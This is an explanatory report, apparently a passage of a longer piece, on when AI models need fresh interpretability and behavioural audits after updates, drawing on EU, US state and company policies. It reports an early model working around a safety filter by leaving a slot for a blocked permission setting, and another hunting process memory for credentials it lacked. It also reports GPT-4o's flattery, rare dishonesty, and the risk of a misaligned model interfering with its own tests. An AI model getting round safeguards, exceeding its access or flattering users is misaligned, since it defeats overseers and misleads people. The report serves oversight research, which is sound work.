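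Such a system can run during training, so it adds almost nothing to A. But it checks only for concepts on a list. Anthropic added features that its researchers noticed during other investigations, which helps, but the system could still miss an aim that nobody has thought of.

AI auditors could search more openly, and many can work at once. If one attempt has a 13% chance of finding a hidden goal, ten independent attempts would have a 75% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because copies of the same agent with the same tools are likely to overlook the same things.

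False alarms may be the bigger obstacle. Every attempt in the benchmark examined a model with a hidden goal, so the results don't show how often the agents would report one in a model that had none. Suppose each attempt on such a model had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and one update in a hundred introduced a hidden goal. With ten attempts on each of 1,000 updates, the agents would find the goal in seven or eight of the ten updates that had one, and would raise at least one false alarm on about 400 of the other 990. Only about one in fifty flagged updates would have a hidden goal. Requiring at least two of the ten attempts to report a goal would cut the false alarms to about 85 updates, but the agents would then find only about four of the ten real goals.

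Each warning therefore needs checking, which is hard to do quickly. In one session, a safety filter stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting. Features for secrecy and policy violation became active as it wrote, but the verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate, including the phrase "deferring the flag to the user is the right call".

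Anthropic thinks the two readings are compatible. It interprets the features as showing that the model was getting around a check, but not that the model thought this was wrong. That may be correct, but an automated auditor with only the features would probably have reported concealment, and one with only the description might have reported nothing.

An auditor can label a feature correctly and still be wrong about how it affects behaviour. Another early version lacked the credentials it needed to finish a programming task and searched the memory of a running process for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the episode, but when the researchers strongly amplified it, the model mostly stopped searching and often refused outright. In other contexts, amplifying features of this kind encouraged the bad behaviour. An auditor can learn what effect a feature has only by experiment,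 and may have to repeat the experiment in each setting that matters.

The 24-hour check of Mythos Preview shows what a fast audit can miss. It found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic still believes this was right. But the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff used the model for long programming sessions. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. It concluded that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks by reckless means, not pursuing a separate hidden goal. An accurate reading of the model's goals would not have shown how dangerous those means could be.

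Anthropic says it missed the behaviour partly because its automated auditor could not imitate very long sessions well, its small group of testers tried too few kinds of work, and a one-day limit encouraged everyone to look for blatant failures. Some of the behaviour was also very rare. Monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%. To have a 95% chance of seeing one example, a tester would need about 30,000 outputs at a rate of 0.01%, and about 1.5 million at 0.0002%. More computers could produce that many outputs in a day, but the outputs would be useful only if the simulated work resembled what staff and customers do.

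Letting models audit related models also carries some risk. In the hidden-objective benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the auditing and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, although two of the researchers had first calibrated the grading by hand on 22 reports. While preparing Opus 4.6 for release under time pressure, Anthropic used the model itself to debug the evaluation software and analyse results. The company did not consider this a significant risk for that model, but it acknowledges that a misaligned model could interfere with its own tests and that hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand.

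The case for automation is therefore strong for questions that an auditor can fix in advance, such as how often a model appears to recognise a test. Anthropic already repeats that measurement with each major release, and cheaper computing will help. For the open-ended question of what a model is trying to achieve, faster reading mostly produces more leads for people to check. To measure how far this is from changing, researchers could give AI auditors a mix of snapshots, some with planted goals and some without, and record the successes, the false alarms and the hours of human checking, which should also count towards A.

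## When do current laws and company policies require a new assessment?

Even a fast audit helps the bank only if someone must repeat it when Juniper changes. European Union rules come closest to requiring a repeat audit before a developer releases an update. Most American laws and company policies apply at fixed intervals, after an incident, or only when a model becomes much more capable.

### What the EU asks of developers

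The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation up to date for as long as the model is available. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic.

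According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the provider does to it later belongs to the same model. Juniper's March and June snapshots are therefore legally one model, even if only the June one has a sales goal. The provider must assess systemic risk throughout the lifecycle, but the Commission describes the timing only loosely, as ongoing measures plus more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

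The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, which the bank could use if Juniper changed without explanation.

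### The events that require a new report

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out more precise duties. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show how they comply with the Act. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its practices align with the code.

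Before releasing a model, a signatory must complete a full assessment of its systemic risks and explain to the AI Office, in a Model Report, why they are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Samwald and colleagues give several examples:

- The model's capabilities or propensities have changed materially, perhaps through further post-training.
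- Customers are using the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier evaluations.

The last example would plausibly cover the discovery that a probe used in the original assessment had gone stale.

If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must finish both the assessment and the new report before releasing the change. Suppose Juniper's developer knew in May that a new reward signal would undermine its case for the model's safety. It would have to finish both before releasing the June snapshot, though it could reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that were still appropriate.

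For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip a report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed, or if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month. If a model is updated as often as GPT-4o was, one six-monthly report could cover two or three updates.

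The developer decides whether a change is material, and the Code sets no numerical threshold. Abraham and Bucknall criticise governance frameworks in general for using terms like "material change" without clear behavioural thresholds. A company is also unlikely to have reasonable grounds to believe that a change is material if nobody there has noticed it.

The risk must also be systemic. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A hidden aim to resist correction would fall under loss of control. Juniper's interest in selling loans to one bank's customers probably would not count as systemic, although it could matter a great deal to those customers.

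### Who performs the assessment, and whether they look inside

The developer's own staff assess the model, and independent evaluators must normally test it too. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, which is twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1.

The Code says that evaluators should get access to activations and gradients "as appropriate". This makes an interpretability audit possible but does not require one. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations, but not interpretability. A developer could probably comply with the Code using behavioural tests alone.

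Small updates may also be exempt from outside evaluation, because a signatory does not need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new version must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. Juniper's March snapshot could serve as the reference for the June one. If the update did not change the model's capabilities but gave it a goal that nobody had detected, the developer could claim the exemption in good faith.

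### Why a small update falls below the EU's compute threshold

A separate test applies when somebody other than the developer modifies a model. The European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

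Suppose Juniper has 200 billion weights and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

which gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold for a modifier is then 2 × 10²⁵.

Suppose the bank fine-tunes Juniper on 100,000 customer conversations of 1,000 tokens each. Training on these 100 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The threshold is more than 160,000 times higher, and the bank would have to train on nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach it. If the bank did not know Juniper's original compute and could not estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still about 28,000 times what the bank used.

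The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, and acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large. But emergent misalignment can result from training that uses far less compute. Nghiem and colleagues trained their models on 1,000 dangerous answers. Doing the same with Juniper, at 500 tokens per answer, would use about one thirty-millionth of the threshold.

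The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a small but dangerous modification created a new model. When someone fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the developer still controls the weights, which the Commission says may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification.

None of this applies to the June update, because Juniper's own developer made it. The developer's duties apply no matter how little compute an update used.

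### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Each developer explains in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, so Juniper's developer would write the rule that determines whether the June update needs a report.

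California's law mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require anyone to inspect a model's internals. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

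New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The reporting duty applies only after an incident has occurred.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, so those developers will no longer decide whether to be audited. But a developer that releases a model every few weeks could release a dozen between audits.

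On 3 December 2026, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement implements a voluntary accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could specify how often the auditors return and whether they get any access to a model's internals.

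### What the companies' own policies require

The leading companies once tied new assessments to specific increases in compute. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to run evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the raw amount adjusted for better training methods. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

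As of May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed. It also required one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition matters more for product updates, which rarely use enough compute to meet the first. Even so, a developer that updates its model every 12 days could release about 15 updates in six months.

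Later versions rely more on judgement about capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new frontier models, significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Neither rule would clearly apply to an update that changed only a model's goals. Anthropic's version 3, from February 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

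These policies leave companies a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies qualified their commitments to significant actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and some had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. The scores date from 2025 and cover only written commitments. A company may do more in practice, as Anthropic does when it repeats its measurement of test awareness with each major release.

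Vague wording matters more now that California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. A developer that promises a new assessment every three months takes on a duty that a court can check, which is a much larger commitment than promising one "as appropriate".

### Two precedents from medicine and hiring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to an AI-based medical device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes planned and describes how it will retrain and test the device and what results each change must achieve. It also assesses the risks of each change and of all the changes together. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

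A similar plan for Juniper might allow monthly training on new banking questions, provided the model still passed tests involving distressed customers. Training with a new reward for selling loans would fall outside that plan, however little compute it used, so the developer would need approval before release.

The EU has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which would include Juniper if the bank used it to assess creditworthiness. If such a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU has postponed the obligations for this kind of system to 2 December 2027.

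Advance approval works only if the developer checks each result, because the same training procedure can succeed once and fail the next time. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained models to detect false answers and repeated each training procedure 59 times, changing only the random seed. With one procedure, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five missed the required level and several scored close to chance.

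A developer needs 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a procedure fails at most 5% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That many runs is impractical for a frontier model. Choi and colleagues' failure rates may not apply to chatbots, because they trained fairly small models for a narrow task, but a regulator would still have good reason to demand tests of every new snapshot.

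Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer can use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, whether or not the tool has changed. The auditor compares how it treats applicants of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups, which doesn't require access to the tool's internals. The employer publishes a summary of the results.

Anyone can check whether an audit is less than a year old, regardless of which changes the vendor considers material. But the law doesn't separately require a new audit when the model is updated. If a vendor changed the model the day after an audit, the employer could keep citing the old result for almost a year.

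### Would any of these rules have caught the GPT-4o update?

None of the EU or state duties applied in April 2025. The table shows what the rules would require if a developer prepared a similar update to a covered model.

| Rule | Who performs the assessment | New assessment before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, with outside evaluators unless exempt | Arguable, but probably not |
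| California's SB 53 | Developer | Only a report, if the developer considers the update substantial |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Probably not |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditor | No, the audit is annual |
| White House accord | Outside auditor | Depends partly on standards due in January 2027 |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks | Developer | No, unless capabilities rose substantially |
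| Anthropic's version 3 | Developer | Probably not, as reports follow a timetable |
| A plan like the FDA's | Developer, under an approved protocol | Yes |
| An audit like New York City's | Independent auditor | No, if the last one is under a year old |

The outcome under EU rules is the hardest to predict. The Code mentions public mental health among the risks that companies should consider, and a model that validates the doubts of hundreds of millions of users could plausibly threaten it. OpenAI also knew that it had added a reward signal. But its tests had shown no serious problem, so it could have concluded in good faith that its safety case still held. Once users had exposed the flattery, the company would have had much stronger grounds to update its report. If it had learned that the model had contributed to serious harm to someone's mental health, it would also have had to report the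 incident within 15 days.

A yearly audit would almost certainly have missed the update. The flattering version was in service for about five days, so an auditor who tested the model on one random day of the year would have had a 1.4% chance of seeing it.

A plan like the FDA's would have required tests of the combined changes, and a new submission if the plan had not covered the reward signal. The tests might not have caught the problem, because OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and a regulator might not have thought to ask for one.

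After the rollback, OpenAI adopted a rule that fits the case better than any of these. It promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability, honesty or accuracy as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. Under that rule, the testers' impression that the April model felt slightly off could have been enough reason to stop the launch. But the promise is voluntary, and OpenAI could keep it without comparing the internals of the old and new models.

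## What events should trigger a new interpretability audit?

Most of these rules would not require anyone to examine Juniper's internals after an update that changed only its goals. Researchers have proposed triggers that come closer to requiring this, but designed nearly all of them for behavioural tests or audits of whole companies. Only Duan's recommendation comes from experiments on concept readers.

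### Stating when a finding lapses

Auditors could start by writing the expiry conditions into the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every certificate specify the model version, the safety settings, how customers access the model, and which changes would count as material. If a material change occurs, the auditor would downgrade the certificate pending a review. Similarly, an aviation company must apply for an amended certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have no agreed definition of a material change, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for materiality.

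*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar request about a real model. Six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, and they wanted Google to state which observed behaviour would invalidate that argument. According to the model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. The reviewers objected that some of the relevant abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the developer will work to increase them.

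An update need not void a whole audit. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that it reopens only the parts whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Suppose the March audit of Juniper made three findings:

- The distress probe detects distressed customers in the March snapshot.
- The March snapshot shows no sign of an aim to sell loans.
- Customers who mention money trouble get replies that do not steer them towards borrowing.

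A new output filter means the auditor has to recheck only the finding about replies. After a new snapshot, the auditor has to recheck all three findings but can reuse the old test messages, labels and scoring rules.

Reynolds also warns that two sound results from different studies don't automatically support a combined conclusion. Suppose an experiment in March showed that strengthening the "loan products" feature made Juniper push loans, and in June the auditor confirms that the feature's label is still accurate. The June check doesn't establish that strengthening the feature still has that effect, because nobody has run the experiment on June's weights. An auditor who repeats only part of an audit also has to check any conclusions that combine old and new results.

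### Dates, events and measurements

A fixed schedule is the easiest trigger to enforce, but it has little to do with whether the model has changed. If updates arrive at random times, each one is in service for an average of six months before a yearly audit, or about six weeks before a quarterly one. Scheduled audits also take just as much effort when the model hasn't changed. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) proposes a way to decide which evidence needs review, but cautions that nobody can calculate a result's loss of validity from its age in days.

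Some subjects can still be audited on a fixed schedule. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-moving subjects such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, releases and incidents as they occur, and the behaviour of the public interface continuously. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats annual audits as the professional baseline for high-risk areas, but notes that findings about frontier AI can lose relevance much faster than auditors can revisit them.

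Facchini would start a new audit after any deprecation notice, announced redirect or change in the model's technical fingerprint. Duan would recheck probes after any training that changes the weights, and do light spot checks after quantization.

The main weakness of event triggers is that somebody has to notice the event. In 2025, infrastructure faults degraded Claude for weeks before Anthropic found them. Facchini's repeat audit may contain another example. On 14 September 2026, `claude-fable-5-1` favoured founders from elite universities by 0.71 standard deviations. Five weeks later the figure was 0.88, though the responses reported the same model name. Facchini can't tell whether this was a lasting change or noise, because the study repeated each model's run only once.

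Event triggers can also require a lot of work. If a full audit takes a team 14 days and the developer updates Juniper 30 times a year, auditing every update takes 420 days of the team's time. External review can be even slower. The six reviewers of the Gemini argument each worked one day a week for three months, about four person-months in total, and they relied on published documents.

Abraham and Bucknall combine events with measurements, and attach a different duty to each:

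- A capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation. It applies if scores on a set of benchmarks or refusals on a fixed set of safety tests shift far enough, or if the model gains a new dangerous capability.
- A drift trigger requires updated documentation. It applies if the model's answers to a large set of prompts move past a threshold.
- A component trigger requires an entry in a log within a fixed time. It applies if the developer changes the system prompt, filters, router, tools, tokenizer or similar parts.

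The proposal presents its thresholds as illustrative and leaves open how to calibrate them. For an audit of goals, what it requires after drift seems too weak. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 would presumably have shown up as drift in its answers, but it involved no new dangerous capability, so OpenAI might have had to publish only a documentation update.

Measurements can detect unannounced changes, but only if the test prompts bring them out. The results also fluctuate. In Facchini's September test of `gpt-5.6-sol`, the preference for elite founders rose from 0.27 standard deviations in the first half of the run to 0.42 in the second. A rule requiring a new audit after a change of 0.1 would have been triggered before the first audit was finished.

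### A graded sequence

These triggers can be combined so that checks requiring few resources determine when to run more demanding ones. The following sequence is a synthesis that no single source proposes in full, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Detect a change, from the developer's notice or an outside monitor, and mark the findings it could affect as pending.
2. Recheck the concept readers on known cases, and repair or replace any that fail.
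3. Compare the new version with the last audited one, using the settings that customers get.
4. Run a full audit if the comparison shows a safety-relevant change, or if the auditor can't interpret it.

The auditor has to prepare for this in March by recording the snapshot's identifier, the prompts, filters and routing, and a set of activations. Facchini adds the audit's own setup to this list, including the exact text of its prompts and its scoring rules. Without that record, a later auditor can't tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

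A sensitive detector could overwhelm the auditor with alarms. A monitor that runs every hour with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 88 false alarms a year. If the auditor acts only when the next test also raises an alarm, and the errors are independent, the number of false alarms falls to about one a year. Many of the remaining alarms will come from real but harmless changes, such as new server software, so an alarm should start only the low-effort check of the readers.

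Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, surveyed 128 practitioners, one of whom cautioned against reassessing a system after every minor change. They recommend reassessing after material changes, in proportion to the risk.

Rechecking a probe after an update requires enough labelled cases to detect a drop in its performance. Suppose the distress probe caught 64% of distressed customers in March. With 50 labelled messages, an unchanged probe could easily score anywhere from 51% to 77% in June, so the auditor could miss a fall of 11 points. With 200 messages, the range narrows to between 57% and 71%.

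If the auditor can't recheck every probe, Duan's predictor can help choose which ones to recheck. When only 30% of the combinations of probe and layer could be rechecked, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler selection methods did.

The auditor has no naturally occurring labelled examples of a model's goals. The nearest substitute is to train a copy of the June snapshot to pursue a known goal, then check whether the tools can detect it. This would show whether the tools work on June's weights at all, though a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

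For the comparison, the auditor should decide in advance what to measure, and average changes are not enough. Suppose "loan products" becomes stronger by 0.2 on 50 test messages and weaker by 0.2 on 50 others. If δᵢ is the change on message i and N is the number of messages, then

(1/N) Σ δᵢ = 0, but (1/N) Σ |δᵢ| = 0.2

The average shows no change, although every message changed. Reynolds gives an example from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the average score typically moved by 0.7 percentage points, while scores on individual questions typically moved by 6.8. Juniper's auditor should therefore also look at the size of the individual changes, and at the tenth of messages that changed most for the worse.

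### Can a developer game the thresholds?

Abraham and Bucknall expect some developers to optimise for the reference tests while their models drift in ways those tests don't measure. They suggest rotating the tests and giving private ones to qualified outsiders, which should reduce the problem but won't eliminate it.

A developer can distort the result without meaning to. Suppose it trains twenty equally good candidates for the June release and picks the one with the lowest score on the auditor's measure of sales pressure. Random error in the measure will make that candidate look better than it is, by about 1.9 standard deviations of the error on average. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating a new version independently of the scores that the developer used to select it. The auditor could do this by testing the version on a second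 set of messages that the developer has never seen.

Even without gaming, each check will miss some harmful updates, and the misses add up. Suppose the auditor has a 95% chance of detecting that a harmful update has occurred, a 70% chance of then flagging it in the comparison, and a 50% chance of then identifying the problem in a full audit. The auditor would find 33% of harmful updates this way, compared with 50% by fully auditing every update.

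However, the sequence takes much less time than fully auditing every update. With 30 updates a year, half a day for each check of the readers, two days for each comparison and three full audits of 14 days each, it takes 117 days instead of 420. The auditor can estimate how many problems the sequence misses by fully auditing a few randomly chosen updates that passed the comparison. A scheduled full audit, at least once a year for example, is a useful safeguard even if no check result has triggered one.

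### Why the last audited version is the right baseline

An auditor who receives the September release could compare it with the August release. The differences would probably be smaller and easier to interpret than those between September and March. But if nobody fully audited the August release, its similarity to September's would be little evidence that either is safe.

Small losses can also accumulate. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version was acceptable if it improved on at least one measure and was no more than 0.05 worse on the other.

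In one simulation, each update made one measure worse by 0.025 and the other better by 0.0125, and the two measures swapped places every time. Each version was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but after two updates both measures had fallen by 0.0125, and after twenty they would have fallen by 0.125. A comparison with the original would reject the second update because it is worse on both measures. Feng and colleagues call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, and it occurred consistently when they tested each version only against the last approved one.

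Testing only against the original can also fail, because it may approve versions much worse than ones already in use. This happened in another simulation, where the software improved for a while and then repeatedly got worse and recovered. By then, the original was an easy standard to meet. Feng and colleagues controlled such errors better when they required each new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it.

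This means only a full audit should reset Juniper's baseline. The auditor should also keep the main measurements from earlier audits, in case quality declines slowly from one full audit to the next. The simulations used simple classifiers with clear scores, so they show how the baseline matters but not how fast a chatbot's goals would drift.

The FDA has recommended a similar baseline for medical devices. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016), its draft guidance advised manufacturers to compare each changed device with the most recently cleared version and to consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then. Counting changes cumulatively also stops a developer from avoiding an audit by splitting one large update into small ones.

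An auditor can compare the current model with the audited snapshot only if somebody keeps that snapshot in a form that still runs. Facchini found that Anthropic promises in its documentation to preserve model weights for as long as the company exists. That helps an auditor only if Anthropic also lets the auditor use them.

### Five updates to Juniper

Suppose first that the developer quantizes the March snapshot to make it cheaper to run. The auditor spot-checks the readers and makes a brief comparison, and if both look normal, a full audit isn't needed. Duan found no unusable probes in 840 tests, which is encouraging, but the tests covered only seven quantized models. Even if the seven counted as independent trials, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 35%. Duan also cites earlier work in which compression damaged a dictionary's features while the model's ability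 to predict text stayed stable, so the auditor should check the dictionary directly.

Next, the bank edits the system prompt. The readers should still fit, because the weights are the same, but the auditor has to rerun the test scenarios with the new prompt and compare the results. Most edits will probably need nothing more. But an instruction to mention loans whenever a customer is short of money would give Juniper a sales aim without any training and justify a full audit of how it treats those customers.

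There is little evidence for this case. Abraham and Bucknall list prompt edits as a component trigger, but they don't measure how an edit affects concept readers. The best reason to rerun the scenarios is that in the experiment where Claude Opus 4.6 chose even numbers for a reward, the effect depended on small details of the prompt.

A change to the reward needs the most caution. Suppose the developer adds a signal based on customers' thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The auditor rechecks every reader, compares the new snapshot with March's, and runs a full audit if the difference is worrying or unclear. It will often be unclear, because model diffing has worked mainly on narrow fine-tuning, so for now a reward change of this kind should normally lead to a full audit.

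The evidence here is also indirect. GPT-4o shows that new reward signals can change a model's behaviour for the worse, but it provides no evidence about how such a change affects concept readers. The closest evidence on that comes from Duan's work on small add-ons to two open models, and none of those add-ons learned from users' ratings.

If the developer changes the router so that distressed customers reach another model, the auditor should check whether that model has a valid audit that covers this use. If not, the model needs a full audit, even if it answers only 1% of messages.

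Google's redirect of `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash` shows why the old result can't be assumed to carry over. The preference for elite founders was 0.41 standard deviations in the older model and 0.61 in its replacement. Facchini treats this comparison as descriptive, and because it measures behaviour, it doesn't show how the two models differ internally.

A new base model requires a full audit, whatever the comparison shows. The old probes may not run on it, and Duan's results don't apply, because every update in that study kept the same architecture. Anchored probes can be transferred between different models but sometimes fail completely, and crosscoders can only help the auditor decide where to look. The auditor can reuse the test messages and scoring rules but has to build and validate new readers.

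### Fixes that can't wait

Waiting for an audit can delay urgent repairs. The FDA's guidance on when a software change to a medical device may need new clearance shows how to exempt some repairs. According to the National Law Review, a manufacturer that changes software solely to strengthen cybersecurity has to document its reasons but doesn't need to seek new clearance. A change that introduces a new risk of significant harm does require a new filing, unless the cleared version already effectively controls that risk.

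The exemption applies only if the change has no other impact on the software or device, according to MPO's *Regulatory Perspectives*. The FDA's flowchart also includes a question about whether the change only returns the device to its last cleared specification.

A rollback to Juniper's last audited snapshot is similar, so the developer should be free to make one immediately, provided the prompt, filters and routing also match the audited ones. The graded sequence would not have delayed OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o or the prompt edit before it, because a developer can log an emergency edit and have it checked afterwards.

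Repairs that involve new training are harder to exempt, because even a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour broadly. The developer could release such a repair provisionally, mark the findings about Juniper's goals as pending, and set a deadline of a few days for the comparison. Customers would know that nobody had yet checked the repaired model, but they would no longer be using one known to be faulty.

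### Who can run the checks

The bank can detect some changes from outside, but every later step requires the weights or someone with access to them. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments in which auditors can examine weights and activations without taking them away. They report that one such system has been tested with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small models outside production. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises under strict confidentiality rules.

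*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and argues that continuous assessment is probably already justified. In the United States, the nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and the banking regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Auditors based at Juniper's developer could recheck the readers on the day of an update.

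Continuous auditing takes more staff on both sides, and auditors who work beside the same people for years may become less independent. The paper suggests that colleagues who don't work at the developer could periodically review the auditors' findings. Until there are enough auditors for continuous work, it recommends reviews of flexible length, although these would be much less thorough.

If a developer refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do. Reynolds would narrow the permitted use if a provider won't freeze a version or explain what has changed. Whenever the bank's monitor confirms a change, the bank could likewise treat the findings about Juniper's goals as lapsed and stop Juniper from discussing loans with distressed customers until an auditor has seen the new weights.
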